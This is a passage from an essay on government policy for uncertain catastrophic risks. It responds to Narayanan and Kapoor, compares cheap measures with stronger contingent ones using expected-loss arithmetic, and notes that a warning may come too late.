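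One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A stricter test is whether they would be adequate in that case. Suppose a measure costs $4,000 and removes 0.5% of the risk in the running example. It saves an expected $5,000 at the lowest estimate, so everyone should buy it. But if the chance is 1 in 100, it reduces the expected loss only from $1 billion to $995 million. Someone who adopted every such measure might still be almost unprotected.

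Governments can combine cheap measures that are justified even at the lowest estimates with preparation for stronger ones, such as a design, a stockpile or a law that takes effect only after a specified warning. They could then agree in advance on what evidence would lead them to act, which Ford's advisers never did. This works only if the warning arrives early enough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. If the first clear sign of a danger could be the disaster itself, a government can't rely on a warning and has to decide about the stronger measure using the estimates it already has.
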